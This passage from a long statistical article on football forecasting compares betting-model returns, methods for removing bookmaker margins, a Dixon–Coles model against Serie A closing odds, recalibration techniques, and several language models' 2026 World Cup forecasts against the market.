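| 0.6 | 66.19% | −0.61% | +1.32% |
| 0.8 | 64.93% | −0.39% | +1.10% |
| 1 | 61.30% | −2.59% | −1.92% |

The bookmakers' favourites won about 69% of the games, a higher accuracy than any version of the model achieved. As γ increased to 0.8, the model's accuracy fell but the return on equal stakes improved. This supports the argument that a bettor can benefit from a model whose errors differ from the market's.

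The evidence for an actual profit is weaker. Equal stakes lost money at every setting, even though the theoretical argument is about equal stakes. The portfolio made a profit at five of the six settings, and Hubáček and Šír call its returns statistically significant. But their standard error of 0.14 points for the best result measures only how much the return varied when they trained the network ten times and bet on the same games. It leaves out luck in the games, which would give equal stakes a standard error of about one point even with a bet on every game at odds of 2.00. Hubáček and Šír also judged the models by accuracy, so the experiment shows that a less accurate model may be able to profit, but not how well calibrated the profitable models were.

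Hubáček and Šír expect the method to extend to markets with more than two outcomes. *Machine Learning in Football Betting* (Allerød and Bargisen, 2025) adapted it to Betfair's odds on the top five European leagues.

### Betting during Premier League matches

No football study discussed here repeats Walsh and Joshi's design, in which one set of models is selected once by accuracy and once by calibration. The closest is the study by Clegg and colleagues, who report both the calibration and the betting returns of their in-match models. Their main model is a Weibull model that starts from Betfair's prices and adjusts for the number of shots.

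For each model, the researchers simulated a bet at every minute of 280 matches on every outcome that the model rated more likely than Betfair's price implied. They used two staking rules. With fixed payouts, the stake was 1 divided by the odds, so a winning bet always returned one unit. With Kelly stakes, each bet started from a fresh bankroll of one unit, so gains and losses didn't compound. They deducted a 2% commission from net winnings in each match.

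The Weibull model was less well calibrated than Betfair's prices, with an ECE of 0.022 against 0.013, yet it returned +1.4% with fixed payouts and +1.0% with Kelly stakes. The table compares it with the other models. The figures in brackets are the number of standard errors each return is from zero, calculated from the study's Sharpe ratios, which measure profit relative to its variation from match to match.

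| Model | ECE | Log score | Return, fixed payouts | Return, Kelly stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, strengths from past scores | 0.018 | 0.718 | +1.0% (0.3) | −1.9% (−0.5) |
| Poisson, strengths from market | 0.020 | 0.708 | +0.7% (0.3) | 0.0% (0.0) |
| Cox process, strengths from market | 0.021 | 0.707 | −0.3% (−0.1) | −0.5% (−0.2) |
| Weibull, strengths from market | 0.022 | 0.706 | +1.4% (0.5) | +1.0% (0.4) |
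| Birth process, strengths from market | 0.044 | 0.749 | +3.2% (1.3) | +2.5% (0.8) |

The birth process had by far the worst calibration and log score but the highest returns. The best-calibrated model in the table had the lowest return with Kelly stakes. Walsh and Joshi found the opposite, but none of the ten returns here is clearly different from zero. The largest is 1.3 standard errors above zero, which is unremarkable for the best of five models.

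The 95% interval for the main Weibull model's return runs from −3.6% to +6.2% with fixed payouts and from −3.8% to +5.9% with Kelly stakes. These intervals are wide for 37,467 bets because the model placed an average of 134 bets on each match, and one late goal could decide most of them. The standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about half a point if the bets had been independent and at odds of 2.00. If the true return were 1.4%, it would take about 3,700 matches, or almost ten seasons, for the return to be twice its standard error.

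The profit also depended on a few matches. Removing the six most profitable makes the return negative with fixed payouts, and removing only two does so with Kelly stakes. The gains came from bets placed when the home side was behind, mostly on the away side, in a season with the second-most away wins in Premier League history. In a more typical season, the same bets might have lost money. Clegg and colleagues also warn that a bettor might not have got the recorded prices, especially around goals, when Betfair suspends betting. They regard the returns as preliminary.

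In a goalless match, the birth process cuts both teams' scoring rates by 30% by minute 20 and by 50% at half-time, which moves its forecasts towards the draw. This unusual feature may explain why its bets differed from the other models'. Hubáček and Šír's argument depends on this kind of disagreement with the market, but luck could explain the profit just as well.

The table gives slight evidence that calibration matters for staking. For all five models, Kelly stakes earned less than fixed payouts on the same bets. All five models were overconfident, and Kelly stakes increase with a model's apparent advantage over the market, so they put the most money on the bets where an overconfident model is most likely to overestimate that advantage. However, the bets for all five models were on the same matches, so this is much weaker evidence than five separate tests.

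### What a betting profit can show

Wunderlich and Memmert (2020), in *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?*, used theory, simulation and data from three sports. They found that a bettor can make money, either by luck or systematically, with a model that is no more accurate than the market. They conclude that betting returns measure profitability adequately but are not a valid measure of accuracy. The same reasoning applies to calibration, since the poorly calibrated model in the example above makes money.

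A loss doesn't show poor calibration either. A forecaster whose probabilities always match the bookmaker's might be perfectly calibrated but would never find a profitable bet, and would lose the margin on any bet they made. The return also depends on how the bettor sizes the stakes. The Weibull model that took its team strengths from past scores made 1.0% under one staking rule and lost 1.9% under the other, with the same forecasts and 36,969 bets. Similarly, the four language models at the 2026 World Cup had nearly identical top picks but very different returns.

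Comparing profits is also a slow way to tell which of two forecasters is better. Suppose A and B each bet one unit on every match at the example odds, A on the away win and B on the home win. The gap between their average returns is 15.3 percentage points, but the results vary so much that it takes about 1,000 matches for the gap to reach twice its standard error. The gap between their Brier scores reaches that level after about 32 matches. The Brier score uses all three probabilities in every match, whereas the betting return depends on one outcome and varies with its odds.

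A record of bets can still help check calibration if it includes the estimated probability for each bet. The bettor can compare the average probability of the chosen outcomes with the share that happened. In the example where the model's errors are always opposite to the market's, the model gives the chosen outcomes an average probability of 42.5%, but only 36.5% of them happen. The bettor still makes 9.6% per bet, so the profits give no reason to suspect a problem, although the model predicted 28.7%. The gap in probabilities reaches twice its standard error after about 250 bets, and the profit does so after about 1,000. A bettor could therefore learn that the stakes are too large well before knowing whether the bets make money.

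## Calibrated models against the betting market

To identify good bets, a bettor needs a forecast that contains information missing from the odds. Good calibration doesn't show that a forecast has such information, because the odds are also well calibrated. When two forecasters are both calibrated, their scores differ because one is better at distinguishing matches with different outcome probabilities. The closing odds, the last prices before kick-off, are the hardest benchmark available for this comparison. We have to remove the bookmaker's margin properly before using them.

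### Favourites, outsiders and the margin

Dividing the inverse of each outcome's odds by the sum of the inverses assumes that the bookmaker spreads the margin evenly. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, tested this on the average closing odds for 84,230 matches in 22 European leagues. They sorted all 252,690 possible bets by the probability that this method gives them. Bets in the lowest tenth, with an average probability of 14%, returned 83 cents per dollar staked. Bets in the highest tenth, with an average of 63%, returned 98 cents. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias.

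We can turn these returns into rough frequencies. *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting* (Whelan, 2024) reports an average margin of 6.9% on the same matches, so a margin spread evenly across outcomes would have returned about 93.5% of stakes on every kind of bet. Outcomes rated at 14% therefore happened about 14% × 0.83/0.935 = 12.4% of the time, and those rated at 63% about 66% of the time. A calibration line through these two points has a slope of about 1.11, so proportional division produces underconfident forecasts.

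The economist Hyun-Song Shin proposed a model in the early 1990s that explains the bias and offers a way to remove it. A share z of the money comes from insiders who already know the result. The other bettors back each outcome in proportion to its true probability. If the bookmaker offers odds of o on an outcome with probability p, the expected payout on it is

z × p × o + (1 − z) × p² × o

The first term is the insiders' winnings, since they have all backed the outcome whenever it happens. The second is the winnings of everyone else, who put a share p of their money on the outcome and win with probability p. Competition limits how much the inverse odds can add up to. The bookmaker keeps the expected payout as low as possible within that limit by making each inverse odds proportional to

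√(z × p + (1 − z) × p²)

With no insiders this equals p, which gives proportional division. With insiders, the square root adds relatively more to small probabilities, so the margin is larger on long shots.

Shin also assumed that the bookmaker makes no profit on average. We can then work backwards from the odds. If r is the inverse of the odds on an outcome and S is the sum of the three inverses,

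p = [√(z² + 4(1 − z) × r²/S) − z] / [2(1 − z)]

Only one value of z makes the three probabilities sum to 1. At z = 0 they sum to more than 1, and the sum falls as z rises, so a computer can find it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Pitcan did this for 17,479 sets of odds and found a median z of 1.7% and a maximum of 6.1%.

Here are both methods for a match with a strong favourite and a 5% margin. Shin's z comes out at 2.6%:

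| | Odds | Inverse of odds | Proportional division | Shin's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1.25 | 80.0% | 76.2% | 77.8% |
| Draw | 6.00 | 16.7% | 15.9% | 15.2% |
| Away win | 12.00 | 8.3% | 7.9% | 7.0% |

The favourite gains 1.6 percentage points and the outsider loses 0.9, which is more than a tenth of its probability. For the much more even match in the first section, Shin's method changes the probabilities only slightly, from 47.6/28.0/24.4 to 48.1/27.8/24.1.

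Whelan shows that the calculation gives a positive z even when there are no insiders, so we shouldn't take z literally as the share of insiders. For an even contest between two teams, with a 5% margin and no insiders, it gives z = 5%. This happens because the formula assumes that bookmakers make zero profit, and so treats their earnings as compensation for losses to insiders. In the 84,230 matches, the correlation between z and the bookmaker's margin was 0.99. Average z was 2.7% in Serie A, where the margin was 5.4%, and 4.7% in the fourth tier of Scottish football, where it was 9.3%.

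The bias can also arise without insiders. In Whelan's model, bettors disagree about the probabilities, and those who back outsiders are less sensitive to the price, so the bookmaker can charge them more. Shin's formula can therefore be a useful correction even if its assumption about insiders is wrong. The bias also seems specific to how bookmakers price win, draw and loss bets, since Hegarty and Whelan found none in Asian handicap odds for the same matches. Asian handicap bets, which deduct goals from the stronger side before settlement, have low margins and attract professional bettors.

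*Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* compares the methods on 90,014 matches and five bookmakers. Proportional division had the worst log score at all five. The common version of Shin's method improved on it by a small amount, 0.0002 to 0.0010. The paper also fits a model that raises each outcome's inverse odds to a common power before dividing by the sum. A power of 1 is proportional division, and a higher power moves probability from outsiders to favourites. The fitted powers ranged from 1.06 at Pinnacle, a low-margin bookmaker, to 1.15 at Interwetten.

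The method with the better overall score can still be worse on draws. Draws are usually outsiders in the bookmaker's odds, but the paper suggests that they carry a weaker bias than wins by the weaker team. That would explain why the methods that correct the bias imply too few draws, as an earlier section noted. Proportional division implied about the right number at all five bookmakers. In *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (2018), which covers seven bookmakers over ten seasons of La Liga, the top Spanish league, proportional division also gave higher draw probabilities than Shin's method.

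Štrumbelj (2016), in *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, found that different methods of deriving probabilities from odds can lead to contradictory conclusions when researchers use odds to measure how uncertain matches are.

### A Dixon–Coles model against the closing odds

Pitcan compared a Dixon–Coles goals model with the closing odds in Serie A. For the market's forecast, Pitcan used Pinnacle's closing odds where available and removed the margin with Shin's method.

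To keep later results out of the forecasts, Pitcan fitted the model to all matches before a given date, forecast the next two weeks, and then refitted it. Of the 7,220 matches in the data, Pitcan used the 2,280 from the 2013–14 to 2018–19 seasons to choose settings such as how quickly old matches lose weight. The test set was the 2,660 matches from 2019–20 to 2025–26, and Pitcan scored the model on it once.

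| Forecaster | RPS | Log score | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing odds | 0.1905 | 0.9620 | 0.5717 | 54.8% |
| Dixon–Coles model | 0.1972 | 0.9858 | 0.5862 | 53.4% |
| Shots-on-target model | 0.2001 | 0.9959 | | 52.9% |
| Base rates | 0.2318 | 1.0846 | 0.6574 | 40.6% |

The Dixon–Coles model uses only past scores, yet it achieves 84% of the market's improvement in RPS over the base rates. The remaining gap is 0.0067 (95% interval 0.0046 to 0.0088), and the market was ahead in all seven test seasons. In accuracy, the market leads by only about 37 correct picks in 2,660 matches. The choice of method for removing the bookmakers' margin can't explain the log-score gap of 0.0238, which is more than twenty times the largest difference that Shin's method made at any of the five bookmakers.

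The squared error on the draw, which the RPS leaves out, is 0.1907 for the market and 0.1918 for the model. This difference is less than a tenth of the gap in Brier score, so nearly all of the market's advantage is in judging which side will win.

Some of the market's advantage also comes from timing, because closing odds reflect injuries and line-ups while the model uses only earlier results. A study that accidentally gave the model later information could easily find that the model beats the market. When Pitcan's auditors deliberately introduced a one-line error that leaked later matches into the fitting, the model's RPS improved by 0.0123 and it beat the market.

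### Does the model know anything the market doesn't?

A forecaster with a worse score can still have useful information. To test for this, Pitcan combined the two forecasts into one. For each outcome,

combined probability ∝ (market's probability)^(1 − w) × (model's probability)^w

and then the three results are divided by their sum. The weight w is the model's share. If the market says 50/28/22 and the model 40/28/32, a weight of one half gives 45/28/27. A weight of 0 gives the market's forecast unchanged.

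A weight of 0.000 gave the best log score on the 2013–19 matches. Because 0 is the lowest weight allowed, this could have been a fault in the search, so Pitcan computed the log score for weights from 0 to 1. The score got steadily worse as the weight rose, in both the earlier matches and the test matches.

This is a stronger result than losing to the market. In the betting example of the previous section, the model's errors were always twice as large as the market's. If the errors are unrelated, the best weighted average of the two forecasts still gives the model a weight of 20%, because some of the errors cancel out. If they are always in opposite directions, the best weight is one third, and the average is exactly right. If they are always in the same direction, the best weight is zero. We would expect a weight of zero if the closing odds already contained everything the model had learned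 from past scores.

The model may have failed because goals are rare and noisy. To check this, Pitcan fitted the same kind of model to shots on target, which are more frequent, and multiplied the expected shots by the league's average of about 0.31 goals per shot on target. When Pitcan combined the two models, the shots model got a weight of 35%, so it contained information that the goals model lacked. In combination with the market, the shots model also got zero weight, as did the two models together.

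These results cover one league and two models that use only public match statistics. Pitcan expects any remaining advantage to lie in information a club might hold privately, such as players' fitness and training loads.

### Is the model better calibrated than the market?

Pitcan reports that the model is better calibrated than the market on home wins. The claim rests on the home-win slopes quoted earlier, which suggest that the market is slightly underconfident. The other measures are less clear:

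| | ECE, home win | ECE, draw | ECE, away win | Slope, home win | Intercept, home win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon–Coles model | 0.0208 | 0.0151 | 0.0270 | 0.995 | −0.054 |
| Closing odds | 0.0285 | 0.0095 | 0.0253 | 1.103 | −0.090 |
| Base rates | 0.0164 | 0.0102 | 0.0062 | 0.191 | −0.321 |

The market had a lower calibration error than the model on draws and away wins. Averaged over the three outcomes, the errors were 0.0210 for the model and 0.0211 for the market. The base rates had a lower error than both, 0.0109, although they don't distinguish one match from another. With 2,660 matches in ten groups, even a perfect forecaster could have an error of up to about 0.022 by chance, so these errors don't show whether the model or the market is better calibrated.

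The slopes are reported without uncertainty intervals, but we can estimate their standard error from Foulley's Champions League study, where the home-win slope had a standard error of 0.13 on 384 matches. Scaled to 2,660 matches, that is about 0.05. The market's slope is then about two standard errors above 1, which is suggestive but not strong evidence that it differs from 1.

The way the margin was removed may account for part of the market's calibration error. Given the market's slope and intercept, a home-win forecast of 30% corresponds to a frequency of 26%, and a forecast of 70% to a frequency of 70%. The error is therefore mostly in forecasts for home sides that are outsiders, where we would expect it if Shin's method had removed too little of the favourite–longshot bias.

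Shin's method may have left about half of the bias in Pinnacle's odds. For the match with a strong favourite, at a margin of 5%, Shin's correction has about the same effect on the gap between the favourite and the outsider as raising the inverse odds to a power of 1.06. The correction shrinks with the margin, and at 2.5% it is equivalent to a power of only 1.03. Pinnacle's margins are low, but the power that fitted its odds best was 1.06. The remaining bias would explain roughly 0.03 of the 0.10 by which the slope exceeds 1, and luck could explain the rest.

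Correcting the market's underconfidence improves its forecasts very little. When Pitcan allowed negative weights in the combined forecast, the best weight for the model on the earlier matches was −0.225. A negative weight divides the market's forecast by the model's less sharp one, which makes the market's forecast sharper. On the test matches, this improved the log score by 0.0006, with a 95% interval that includes zero, compared with the market's lead of 0.0238 over the model. If the market is slightly miscalibrated, correcting this would widen its lead.

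Calibration can also depend on when we read the price. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that prices for US sports on the exchange Kalshi closely matched how often the outcomes occurred in mid-game, but matched poorly in the last ten minutes.

### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects a miscalibrated model's probabilities by fitting an adjustment rule to matches left out of the model's training, then applying the rule to new forecasts.

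Temperature scaling is the simplest method for three outcomes. It has a single parameter, the temperature T:

1. Raise each of the three probabilities to the power 1/T.
2. Divide the results by their sum.

A temperature T above 1 moves the forecast towards one third for each outcome, and a T below 1 makes it more extreme. We choose the T with the best log score on the held-out matches.

Forecaster B, who says 80/12/8 for matches that end 45/28/27, needs a temperature of about 4.3. Raising B's probabilities to the power 1/4.3 gives 0.950, 0.611 and 0.556, and dividing by their sum gives 44.8/28.9/26.3. B's expected log score falls from 1.376 to 1.070, almost the same as A's 1.069. B's accuracy stays at 45%, because raising three numbers to the same positive power never changes their order. Temperature scaling therefore never changes the top pick, and a study that reports only accuracy would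 show no improvement.

For the same reason, temperature scaling can't fix a model that gets the balance between outcomes wrong. If a model gives 45/20/35 for the same matches, no temperature will raise the draw's probability above the away win's. Several other methods are more flexible.

Logistic recalibration adjusts each outcome's probabilities using the slope and intercept from that outcome's calibration regression. This can raise every draw forecast, for example. The three adjusted probabilities usually don't sum to 1, so we divide them by their sum, but Silva Filho and colleagues point out that the result may no longer be calibrated. They also warn that some versions of the logistic method make a well-calibrated forecaster worse, because the curve they fit can't leave the probabilities unchanged. The version that uses log-odds leaves them unchanged when the slope is 1 and the intercept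 is 0.

Isotonic recalibration uses the merging procedure from the section on reliability diagrams to replace each forecast with the observed frequency of its group. It can correct errors of almost any shape, as long as the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises. With few matches it may turn a forecast into 0%, which risks an infinitely bad log score. It is also hard to extend to three outcomes, because it needs to sort forecasts from low to high, and sets of three probabilities have no single order. In practice we apply it to each outcome separately and divide the results by their sum, as in the logistic method.

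Dirichlet recalibration adjusts all three probabilities together. It fits a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions that sum to 1, to the forecasts for matches that ended in a home win, and does the same for draws and away wins. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each result for any new forecast. The logarithm of each new probability, before the three are scaled to sum to 1, is a constant plus a weighted sum of the logarithms of all three old ones. Temperature scaling is the special case in which each outcome depends only on its own old probability, with the same weight 1/T. The full version has eight independent parameters, so it needs far more matches than temperature scaling. It can change which result is most likely, but it would leave the six wrong forecasts from the earlier section unchanged, because their errors cancel out in its formula.

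None of these methods adds information about a match, just as relabelling the forecasts added none in the earlier 100-match example. For the Dixon–Coles model, Pitcan fitted a temperature of 0.99, which changes a 60% forecast to about 60.3%. The results in the table above include this correction. The model was already nearly calibrated, and the correction did not close the gap to the market.

Recalibration can also improve the market's forecast. The model that raises inverse odds to a common power is equivalent to temperature scaling, and the fitted powers of 1.06 to 1.15 correspond to temperatures of 0.94 to 0.87.

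### What a calibrated model is good for

A model that predicts less accurately than the betting odds can still estimate quantities that the odds don't cover. Pitcan used the Dixon–Coles model to estimate how much each remaining match mattered to a club's season. This measure, called match leverage, is the club's probability of reaching its goal if it wins the match, minus the probability if it loses.

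For example, on 1 March 2026 Fiorentina was 16th in Serie A with 24 points and twelve matches left, and needed to finish 17th or higher to avoid relegation. Pitcan simulated the rest of the season 20,000 times. To get the leverage of the match at Lecce, we count how often Fiorentina stayed up in the simulated seasons where it won that match and in those where it lost. The same simulations can be used for every match.

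| Match | Stays up after a win | After a draw | After a defeat | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecce (away) | 98.7% | 95.9% | 91.4% | 7.3 points |
| Verona (away) | 98.2% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 5.5 points |
| Atalanta (home) | 99.0% | 96.6% | 94.9% | 4.1 points |
| Inter (home) | 98.8% | 97.1% | 95.5% | 3.3 points |

The trip to Lecce mattered more than twice as much as the home match against Inter, the eventual champions. Pitcan concludes that the Inter match was the best one for resting a tired player. Pitcan explains this by saying that a defeat by Inter was already expected, but that affects how likely each result was, not the difference it would make. A win is worth three points in either match. A more likely reason is that a win at Lecce also takes points from a rival for survival.

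Sorting finished simulations by result is valid only if the simulator draws each match independently. If it drew each team's strength once per season, as Elvidge's now does to avoid overconfident league tables, Fiorentina would more often be weak in the seasons when it lost at Lecce, and the leverage would come out too high. We would then have to fix the result at Lecce and simulate the other matches again with the same team strengths.

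The simulation gave Fiorentina a 96.4% chance of avoiding relegation and an average of 41.4 points. The club finished 15th with 42 points. Pitcan treats this as a check that nothing was badly wrong, since one season is weak evidence for the probabilities.

### Seven language models against the closing odds

Pitcan's model used only past scores. A language model with web search can also read team news and betting odds. The 2026 World Cup provided a test of such models on matches whose results they couldn't have memorized.

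Schröder and colleagues asked seven language models to forecast all 104 matches and recorded every answer before kick-off. Each model forecast each match before that stage of the tournament began, a day before the match and two hours before it. At each of these times, it made forecasts with and without web search, using two versions of the prompt in each case. One version asked for the most likely score first and the other for the probabilities first. This gave twelve forecasts per model for each match, or 8,736 in total.

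For the comparison with the market, they used the forecasts made two hours before kick-off with web search and the probabilities first. They collected closing odds from 15 to 25 bookmakers per match, removed each bookmaker's margin by proportional division, and took the median probability for each outcome, rescaled to sum to 1. Here are the closing odds, five of the seven models, and the average of all seven:

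| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score | RPS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.497 | 0.842 | 0.150 | 63.5% |
| Closing odds | 0.498 | 0.844 | 0.150 | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.500 | 0.846 | 0.152 | 64.4% |
| Average of the seven models | 0.507 | 0.857 | 0.154 | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.517 | 0.871 | 0.158 | 61.5% |
| Mistral Large | 0.518 | 0.875 | 0.159 | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.529 | 0.888 | 0.163 | 60.1% |

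Gemini's lead over the closing odds is 0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.008. Gemini was the best of seven on these matches, which makes its result slightly better than it would be on new ones. Mistral had the highest accuracy in the table but the second-worst Brier score.

A lead this small could also depend on how the researchers removed the margin. In the earlier match with a strong favourite, Shin's method improves the market's Brier score by 0.011 if the favourite wins. Favourites did unusually well at this World Cup, so another method might have given the closing odds the better score.

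Gemini's forecasts are close to the market's, but it may not have reached them independently. With web search on, the models' explanations mentioned odds or markets 60 percentage points more often than with search off. Search also improved the average Brier score of forecasts made a day before the match from 0.535 to 0.512, the clearest effect in the study. Ding and colleagues studied the same tournament and also found that the models' probabilities followed the odds closely. Pitcan's combined forecast would be the right way to test whether Gemini added anything to the odds, but 104 matches are too few to estimate the weight well.

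The models also made similar forecasts, with an average correlation of 0.943 between two models' probabilities for the same match. Averaging all seven forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 compared with the typical model, and the average did worse than Gemini or GPT-5.5 alone.

Schröder and colleagues found no consistent calibration error across the three outcomes. The models gave draws an average probability of 24.7%, which was 3.2 percentage points below the 27.9% of matches that were draws. The 95% interval for this difference runs from 12.5 points too low to 4.9 points too high, so the models may have underestimated draws badly or not at all. The 27.9% figure corresponds to 29 draws, but two other studies of the tournament counted 27, possibly because they treated some knockout matches differently. With 27 draws, the gap shrinks to 1.3 points.

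We cannot infer the models' draw probabilities from their predicted scores. The models predicted a drawn score about four percentage points more often when the prompt asked for the probabilities first than when it asked for the score first, but their average draw probability was 0.2 points lower. Establishing an error of 3.2 points in the draw probabilities at two standard errors would take roughly 750 matches, or seven World Cups of this size.
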